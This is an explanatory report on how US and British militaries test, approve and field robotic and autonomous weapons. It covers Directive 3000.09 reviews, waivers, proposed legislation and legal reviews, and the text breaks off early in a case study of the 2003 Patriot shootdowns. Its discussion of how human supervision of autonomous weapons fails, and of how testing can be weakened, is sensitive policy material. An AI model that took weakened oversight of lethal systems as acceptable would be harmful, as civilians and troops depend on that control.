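# How military robots move from testing to fielding: human control, reliability and the decision to deploy

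## The stages between testing and fielding, and who decides

Military robots are aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and munitions that carry no crew and rely on software for part of their work. Armed forces have used remote-controlled machines for decades. Many newer ones steer themselves, and some can pick out targets, so their behaviour in the field is harder to predict. Before troops receive a robot, someone must judge it ready on the basis of a series of tests, reports and signatures. The United States publishes its test laws and much of its test policy, which makes its process the easiest to describe. Most armed forces, including China's, appear to publish little about what they require of a robot before fielding it.

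### The basic terms

A human-machine team is a group of people and robots that share a task and succeed or fail together. If a robot finds a minefield but its operator misreads the display and leads the platoon into it, the team has failed, even though every component met its specification.

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks a system against its specification. Both the manufacturer and the government do it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Only the government does operational testing. Ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it accomplishes the mission (effectiveness) and whether a unit can keep it running (suitability).

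A demonstration is weaker evidence than either. It is an arranged event that shows a system can do something, usually in only a few trials under chosen conditions. A machine that fails in four runs out of ten still has about a one in thirteen chance of completing five runs without a failure, and an audience that sees only those five runs will be impressed.

An exit criterion is a result that a programme must show before it may move to the next phase. For example, a ground robot might have to halt within two seconds of losing its radio link in at least 58 of 60 trials. A programme can fail a criterion this specific, whereas almost any result could pass if the criterion asked only for "adequate behaviour" when the link drops.

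Ordering a system in quantity (the production decision) and giving it to operational units for use (fielding) are separate decisions, and either can come first. A defence ministry can order hundreds of robots that then sit in a depot while engineers finish the software, and a unit can use a few prototypes in combat before anyone has decided to mass-produce them. An announcement that a robot is "approved" may refer to either decision.

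### In, on and out of the loop

Control of a weapon is separate from control of the vehicle that carries it. A robot can drive itself across a field and still fire only when a soldier tells it to. Common terms such as "human in the loop" refer to control of the weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories.

A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a soldier marks a tank on a screen and the missile steers itself there. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, even if it needs no help after launch, because a person chose the target.

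With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. For example, a ship's gun may fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor monitors the screen. How useful this oversight is depends on how many seconds the sailor has to stop the gun and on what the screen shows.

When the human is out of the loop, nobody needs to act after activating the robot. For example, a crew can launch a drone that searches an area and dives on any radar it detects, even when out of radio contact.

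American policy does not ban any of the three, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that varies with the weapon and the setting.

### One robot's path to the troops

A hypothetical example is a tracked vehicle the size of a small car, with a machine gun on top, that the US Army wants for the infantry. It drives itself along a route. Its camera software draws boxes around what it classifies as enemy soldiers, and a soldier some way behind chooses a box and authorises fire, so there is a human in the loop.

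The manufacturer tests the vehicle first, measuring braking distance, engine life, gun accuracy, how often the camera software misses a person or wrongly flags a tree stump, and what the vehicle does when the radio fails. Government developmental testers run their own trials or review the company's data. The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, compares the results with the exit criteria and decides whether to go on.

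Before soldiers may handle the robot, it needs a safety release, a formal statement that troops may use it in a test or in service, under stated limits. The release is based on a hazard analysis backed by test data, including whether the gun can fire with the safety on and whether the stop button works at full range. In the US Army, the release is signed by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the office buying the robot. The limits deserve as much attention as the signature. If everyone must stay 50 metres from the loaded vehicle, the Army will learn little from the trial about infantry walking beside it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, has argued that test safety rules should take account of the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew (CNAS (2025)). That argument is persuasive for a drone over an empty range, but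 less so for an armed vehicle in the middle of a platoon.

Soldier trials follow. Guidance from the Department of Defense (2023) calls for developmental tests in which actual operators run whole missions in a controlled setting, to collect data on the controls and avoid surprises later. Testers write up the soldiers' performance and complaints, and the programme manager then decides what to redesign. Before the operational test, the service has to certify that the robot is ready for it.

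The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for that test. The robot must be representative of the version the factory will build or the troops will receive. Trained operators must use it in realistic terrain and weather, against the threats it would meet, including cyberattack and jamming. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from its purchasing offices, that runs the test and reports the result. For systems on a special oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also writes an independent report.

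Meanwhile, military lawyers must determine that the Army can use the weapon lawfully. If the robot had chosen its own targets, it might also have needed senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials.

Next, an official whom the Pentagon calls the milestone decision authority decides whether to approve production, based on the test reports, the cost, the state of the factory and the need for the weapon. For the largest programmes this official can be an under secretary of defense, while decisions on smaller purchases stay within the service. The test agencies advise but have no vote. The vehicles in the operational test traditionally come from a small batch approved earlier, called low-rate initial production, so this is not the first order for robots.

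The US Army requires a separate approval, called materiel release, before an infantry company can receive a robot. It is a formal finding that the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. The evidence includes the earlier test results as well as manuals, spare parts, a training course and a list of known hazards.

### What the law requires before full-rate production

Much of this sequence is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change, but Congress has fixed one part in law. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. Before testing begins, the test director must approve the test plan as adequate in writing. Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable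 for combat. The final decision to go beyond low-rate production cannot be made until the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees have that report.

Computer modelling and simulation alone cannot satisfy the testing requirement. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. That exception could matter a good deal for robots, because a company's engineers may be the only people able to repair the autonomy software.

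The law requires testing and a report to Congress before full-rate production, but the report does not have to be favorable. Once Congress has received it, the Pentagon can order full-rate production even if the director found the weapon unfit for combat. The same section has a separate rule for use. If the Pentagon decides to use a system operationally before the full-rate decision, the director must report as soon as practicable after that decision.

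A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires live-fire testing before production beyond low rate. Testers examine how well covered systems survive attack and how lethal major munitions and missiles are. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* explains that survivability testing focuses mainly on casualties among a system's users. This fits robots awkwardly, because an uncrewed vehicle has no users aboard.

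Many robots never come under the operational test law. Unless the Secretary of Defense designates it as major, a programme counts as major under section 4201 only if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on developing it or more than $4.5 billion on buying it, in 2024 dollars. Congress raised the thresholds to these figures in December 2025, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that this leaves fewer programmes under the stricter rules. An army buying robots at $1 million each would have to plan on more than 4,500 of them to pass the procurement threshold. The definition also excludes programmes on two of the fast routes, the middle tier and the software pathway, whatever they cost.

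Such programmes are still subject to testing, because the Pentagon's instruction covers every route and the director can put smaller systems on the oversight list. But this protection is weaker, since the department wrote those rules and can change them.

In section 218 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Congress also ordered an alternative test pathway for programmes that the Secretary designates and for new programmes in software and related hardware. These programmes are exempt from initial operational testing and from the usual test master plan. Instead, each service writes a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing, and gathers data continuously from prototypes and fielded systems. For programmes under oversight, the test director keeps unrestricted access to the raw data and still publishes an assessment, but cannot require advance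 approval of tests. The act gave the Secretary 180 days to issue guidance. Congress may soon revise the pathway, since the U.S. Senate's defence bill for the following year, *S. 4784* (2026), has a section on improving it.

### The shorter American routes

The middle tier of acquisition is for work that should take two to five years, and the U.S. Code divides it into two paths. Rapid prototyping aims to field, within five years, a prototype that the service can demonstrate in an operational environment and that leaves some usable capability behind. Troops can therefore be using a robot before anyone has decided to produce it in quantity. Rapid fielding is for proven technology, with production due to begin within six months of an approved requirement and fielding due to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programmes,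 in which the Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion.

An other transaction agreement is a type of contract that a programme can combine with any of the routes. It is exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules, which appeals to technology companies that have never sold to the government. The Pentagon can give a company a production contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype project and the project succeeds. The weakness is that the parties define success in the agreement, and they may require little more than a demonstration. The agreement does not itself cancel an operational test.

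The most drastic route is urgent-need fielding, which the U.S. Code reserves mainly for equipment that a service can field within two to 24 months using available technology and little development. A senior official may waive laws and regulations on testing, production and fielding once the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary has found in writing that, for example, a gap in equipment is likely to cause combat casualties. The goal is a contract within 15 days.

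The official cannot waive the urgent-need law itself, which still calls for an operational assessment under procedures set by the test director. The person deciding on deployment must be told of any shortfall against the original requirement, but the Pentagon cannot adopt a rule under which a shortfall alone decides the matter. A commander whose troops are dying because they lack a jammer may well prefer a poor one to none, and the law allows that choice. It also gives the test director access to records from the field so that the director can finish the evaluation after the equipment is deployed.

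### Why autonomy strains the scheme

This process was developed for machines that stay the same after testing. A gun that shoots straight in Arizona will usually shoot straight elsewhere, and testers can measure the effects of heat and dust. Test results are a less reliable guide to how software that has learned from examples will perform in new conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that the behaviour of such models often depends heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate. The imaginary robot's camera might work well in summer woodland but badly in snow, or when enemy soldiers carry umbrellas. Ten such conditions with three settings each make 59,049 combinations, more than any army will test with a real robot.

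The manual's partial solution is to hold some data back from the developers. They train the model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and share a third set with the testers. A fourth set stays hidden from the developers and includes cases unlike anything in the training data. This hidden set guards against a model that does well only on examples its developers had access to, but it cannot test for conditions that nobody thought to include.

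Software also changes after the test. Developers may retrain the model every few weeks, and according to the manual, the same training data can yield different models on different runs. A production decision rests on a report about one version, which the developers may have replaced by the time Congress reads about it. American policy therefore requires new testing when a change, such as one made through machine learning, alters how a weapon operates, and the manual extends evaluation into the system's service life. The alternative pathway of 2025 goes further in the same direction. There is a good case for it, but it removes the fixed point at which a programme must show its results before it can expand.

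The manual directs testers to evaluate the operator and robot as a team, including whether people can use the controls and interpret the model's decisions. A good score therefore applies to a particular pairing of robot and operator. It may no longer hold if a tired soldier with half the training operates the imaginary robot, or if one soldier has to supervise four of them, even if the software is identical. Better software can make human supervision worse, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

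The Pentagon's guidance on testing autonomous systems is still incomplete. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. The department's manual on operational testing concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, until test procedures for both mature.

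## What American and British rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded

In the United States, a weapon that chooses its own targets must meet requirements beyond the ordinary tests and approvals. The Pentagon has had a separate policy for such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the version that took effect in January 2023, lists what senior officials must verify before such a weapon enters development and again before troops receive it.

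Under the directive, a service may build a weapon that kills without further human input, as long as the weapon passes the review or fits an exemption. People often misread the directive as requiring a human in the loop, a mistake that the Washington research institute CSIS corrected in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego 2026). It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline,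 so some details of the 2023 rules may be out of date.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not a crew is aboard. It leaves out cyber tools, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. An unarmed robot boat is therefore outside the policy, even if it sails itself. The directive also excludes mines, even though a mine attacks whatever sets it off with no further human decision.

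Within those limits, an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits an exemption. There are four:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves. A weapon with such a mode needs the review even if its crews are told to leave the mode switched off.
- Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack. They may engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles and drones, and not people.
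- Supervised weapons may also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt. Jamming is the obvious case.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The earlier text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had only the other three exemptions. It also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. Dropping that rule probably changed less than it seems to, because a robot designed to choose its own targets when the radio fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text that mode alone brings it into the review.

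A programme that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require anyone to publish it.

### What the reviewers must verify

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, must approve the weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary responsible for research must also approve it before development, and the one responsible for acquisition must do so before fielding. The Pentagon's test office has no vote but advises these officials through a working group, which also includes members from the general counsel's office and the Joint Staff.

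| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | The service has demonstrated this with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and cyber protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
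| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance and reliability under those conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate condition | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, and have training and doctrine that explain the limits of the autonomy |
| AI ethics policy | Plans exist to comply with it | Deployment and use will comply with it |
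| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Before development, the reviewers also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get new instructions from an operator. They check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

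Most of these conditions are soft exit criteria. The table contains no numbers because the directive has none. The research under secretary must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets none itself. Read strictly, the fielding condition on testing requires only that tests assess reliability. The only result they must have demonstrated is that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Elsewhere the directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and the three officials decide how much is sufficient.

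The glossary is more explicit than the main text about what minimising failure means. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon could not meet it by never firing.

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it, and explicitly includes prototypes. If a service sends 50 armed drones to a war, it needs the fielding review even if it calls them an experiment. It can use them in exercises without that review.

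### A loitering munition that picks its own target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose the US Army has one with a camera and a model trained to recognise tanks.

Whether the munition counts as autonomous depends on the orders it can accept. If its crew has spotted four tanks on a road and sends it after them, it is semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last ten kilometres out of radio contact, because the column is a "specific target group" under the directive. If the crew draws a box on a map and orders it to attack any tank of a certain model inside, it is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific group. The aircraft and most of the software could be identical in both cases. The munition needs senior review once the Army intends to use it in the second way. Giving the crew a stop button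 does not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

The officials would then have to be satisfied that crews can exercise judgment with this weapon. A good test would give 20 trained crews realistic maps and intelligence reports, some with a refugee column or a bus depot inside the box. Testers could count how many crews launched when a panel of experienced commanders would have refused. The directive would allow this test, but also a much easier one.

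The reliability of a munition's detections depends on where it is used. Suppose trials show that its camera recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes one truck in 200 for a tank. In a patch of desert with five tanks and 20 trucks, it would flag 4.75 tanks and 0.1 trucks on average, so about 2 per cent of its detections would be wrong. In a district with five tanks and 400 trucks, it would flag two trucks on average, and the share of wrong detections would rise to about 30 per cent. Test results from the desert are therefore weak evidence of how the same munition would perform in the district, and the directive sensibly treats a substantially different operating environment as a reason for a new review.

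The munition also has to stay within its assigned area and time limit. If the enemy jams the radio, it cannot get new instructions, so when it can no longer meet those limits it has to break off the attack, perhaps by flying to a safe point and disarming. Sixty test flights without a failure to break off would still be compatible, at a 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent.

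A weapon that blows itself up is difficult to monitor after fielding. Unless it transmits its last images, the Army may never learn whether it hit a tank or a truck, and the programme will have little data to detect a rise in the error rate. A requirement to send back images would be hard to meet where the enemy is jamming, which is also where an autonomous munition is most useful.

Another requirement is quick reprogramming. If the enemy puts out plywood decoys, engineers should be able to retrain the camera's recognition model in days. But the need for speed may tempt them to cut testing as well, and a model that has learned to ignore plywood may also have learned to ignore tanks under camouflage nets.

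Given these figures, the three officials could reasonably approve the munition for open desert, with a cap on the size of the box, and refuse it for the district full of trucks. They could also approve it for both without violating the directive, if the lawyers agreed.

### When the software changes

After initial operational testing, further changes must undergo suitable testing, as directed by the Pentagon's test office, to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The 2012 version required retesting after any further change, without that qualification.

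The directive organises retesting around operating states. For the loitering munition, these might be searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. Engineers can draw up a matrix showing which states can follow which. Testers must examine each new or revised state. If the matrix changes, for example because an update lets the munition go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

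This suits software that programmers wrote as explicit rules. It is less useful for a camera model that developers retrain on new pictures, because retraining may change which targets the munition chooses without changing the matrix. The general rule on changes still applies to the retrained model, but the matrix will not help determine how much testing is enough.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and the working group advises when a service asks. Commanders in the field need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

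Some evidence suggests that monitoring gets less attention than the policy calls for. The audit agency GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, out of more than 300, for a report in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four reported that their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which the directive also applies to weapons. The sample is small and includes surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not know yet whether monitoring would continue after deployment.

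### The waiver, and how often anyone has used the review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the waiver a significant loophole.

The waiver covers the two approvals and the conditions attached to them. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and for designs that allow human judgment are in other sections and stay in force. The 2012 directive expressly protected the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version does not, so the Deputy Secretary can apparently waive the condition that makes senior approval depend on a legal review. A different paragraph of the directive and other Pentagon policies still require each service to conduct one.

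Little is known about how often the review takes place. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. This may mean that the services had built nothing outside the exemptions, or that developers had steered their designs towards the exemptions to avoid an untried process, so that the rule influenced designs without ever being applied. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss whether any reviews had taken place under the new version.

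The 2023 revision at least made the process easier to follow by adding a flow chart and the working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought it turned a vague procedure into one that officials could carry out, without placing major new limits on the weapons.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to keep it informed about autonomous weapons. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service. A law for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a law for fiscal 2026 requires notice of every waiver. If the Pentagon complies, the committees should know how many weapons have gone through the review, but the public will know only if someone releases the figures.

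### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not define "appropriate", the key word in its standard for human judgment. Testers deciding whether a weapon meets the standard therefore have no set rule for how many seconds an operator needs, how large a search area may be, or how much the operator must know about what is in that area.

In a white paper of August 2018, the American government said that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of a single weapon. A commander exercises judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control and may happen well before the weapon finds a target.

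The reply is right that no single level suits every weapon. A sailor guarding a ship against missiles has seconds to act, and a rule requiring a human decision for each shot could lead to the loss of the ship. The same rule might be reasonable for a munition that circles over a town for half an hour. The objection is that each programme could set its own level in advance, in terms that testers can measure, but the directive does not require it to. For the loitering munition, the Army might specify that nine crews in ten must correctly describe what the munition will and will not attack before they launch it. If the programme chooses its measure after seeing the results, the standard rules out almost nothing.

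Officials describe American practice as stricter than the policy requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same article, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and suggests that future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but Directive 3000.09 does not require the Pentagon to keep to the practice the official described.

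### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The company argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. The Pentagon held that the law, not a vendor, should set the limits. Hegseth had ordered in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) called the department's actions against the company unprecedented and coercive. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline carried alongside C4ISRNET's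 *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A military that depends on a model cannot easily let its maker decide which missions are acceptable, and elected governments have a better claim to that decision than companies do. But Anthropic was making a factual claim about reliability, and "any lawful use" does not address it, because a use can be lawful in principle and still be beyond what the model can do. Senior review is supposed to catch that problem, which makes the lack of public information about the review more troubling.

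The argument also showed how little agreement there is about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This change would matter for a language model that ranks targets on a headquarters computer. The model fires nothing, and a human may approve each strike on its list, so under the present definitions the weapon at the end of the chain is semi-autonomous.

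### The attempt to write the criteria into law

The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09, which it wrote itself. On 8 June 2026, three days after the order to update the directive, two Democratic senators introduced a bill that would put much of it into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) takes many of its conditions from the directive almost word for word and would extend them to military AI that is not part of a weapon.

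The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The bill confusingly calls these "levels of human judgment", though they are levels of risk and do not specify how much judgment anyone must exercise. Weapons at both levels face the same checks, but other AI systems at Level 2 also require an assessment of their effect on privacy.

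A weapon would need verification earlier than it does now, before prototyping or formal development, whichever came first. It would need verification again before fielding. The earlier check could be important for robots on the fast purchasing routes, since troops may be using a prototype before formal development begins. But fewer people would have to agree. The research under secretary alone would verify the weapon before prototyping, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. The policy under secretary would lose the vote they now have at both stages.

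Each verification would last three years. This would be stricter than the directive, whose approvals do not expire, though three years is a long time for software that developers keep retraining. A variant that is "substantially similar" to a verified weapon would also count as verified, which again raises the question of what "substantially" means. Fielded weapons without a valid verification, including those exempt from the old review, would have to go through the process as if the military had never deployed them, unless one of the bill's exceptions applied.

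After fielding, the service would have to monitor for changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon. The test office would have to ensure that every covered system is adequately tested, however it is bought, and the defence secretary would report to Congress each year until 2037. The bill has no general waiver for urgent need, but it lets the research under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. It is unclear how long this waiver can last, because the bill calls it temporary but allows it to last "longer than one year".

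Some of the exceptions are broader than the directive's. Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks would be exempt whatever kind of site they defend, whereas the directive exempts only those that protect bases and vehicles with people in them. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

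Comparing supervised and unsupervised versions of a weapon is a better test than asking whether it has "appropriate" human involvement, because the results can be measured. The services could fly both versions against the same targets, with the same civilian traffic, and count the mistakes. But the bill does not require such a trial or say how much better the unsupervised version must perform. If the supervised version performs badly because its crew had a poor screen and two days of training, the comparison will make the unsupervised version look better than it is.

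The bill would also prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines those levels only by risk, so a court or a tester could not tell from the bill whether someone had broken the ban. A separate ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is much clearer.

### What the Senate committee did with it

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their proposal. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows that proposal, and also accepted substantial parts of another bill from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

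The committee's main improvement is to spell out some of what human judgment involves. Systems must let operators supervise them and intervene or stop them, and must have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. They must also give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Engineers can test for all of these, for example by pressing the stop button or checking whether the log shows why a munition targeted a truck. The text also creates a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one service might learn from another's accident.

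However, the list describes equipment more than judgment. A weapon could have all these features and still give its operator three seconds to decide. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill did not detail what the required judgment would involve. The committee would also assign the testing to an office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

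None of this was law in early December 2026, and the autonomy provisions could still change or be dropped. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on taking up its bill, S. 4784, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported in late November that lawmakers were still working on a negotiated version. In early December some members were still pressing to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

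### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has no equivalent of the American list of weapons that do and do not need senior review. Its government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. Since 2022 its policy has required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

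Britain's working rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, from maintenance software to weapons, and requires more scrutiny for riskier uses. A team must assess the risks of each use, including ethical risks, and record what it has done to reduce them. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI to oversee the process. Broadly, an organisation can accept lower risks itself, while the most serious cases go to the ministry's most senior leaders or to ministers.

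The loitering munition would presumably rank near the top of that scale whether or not its crew chose the individual tank. This is an advantage over the American approach, which depends heavily on whether a weapon meets a definition. The drawback is that a team's own risk assessment decides how far up the hierarchy its case goes, and teams have an incentive to understate the risk.

British defence safety rules also differ in relying on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the munition, the team would have to use its camera trials to argue that the error rate is tolerable over this kind of terrain, and a reviewer could challenge any step. An American programme could make the same argument, but the directive's list of conditions does not require it to explain how the test results support the conclusion.

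### The legal review and its evidence

Both countries also review new weapons for legality. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct its reviews. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review, and Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

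The lawyers ask, among other things, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For an artillery shell, the second question depends mostly on how far from the aiming point the rounds land, which testers can measure in a few days on a range. For the loitering munition, it depends on how often the camera mistakes a truck, a tractor or an ambulance for a tank in each kind of terrain and weather where the Army plans to use it. If testers never flew the munition near tractors, the lawyers have no basis for an opinion about using it on farmland. They can ask for more tests or limit their approval to the conditions tested.

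Article 36 does not specify any tests, or how large a change makes an existing weapon "new". A state can decide for itself whether a retrained camera model needs another review. It does not have to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely check what evidence its lawyers had.

The time available for these reviews may be shrinking. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memorandum, officials are also to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. Ten days may be enough to review a new version of a familiar jammer, but it is enough for a gun that identifies hostile aircraft without human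 input only if testers have already measured how the gun performs around friendly aircraft.

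## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: when human supervision failed

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a large radar, several launchers and a control station, where a crew watches the radar's tracks on screens. By the 2003 Iraq war, the system had been in service for almost two decades, and the Army had tested and upgraded it repeatedly. In the war's first two weeks, Patriot missiles fired under human supervision destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

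Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of its crews. Unlike Safeguard, Patriot operates where friendly jets fly, and the Army's first guidance was to leave automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

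The first shootdown of 2003 came at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when a Patriot hit a British Tornado GR4A returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) relayed a newspaper report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was supervising it. On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18C near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

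### One minute in Kuwait

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

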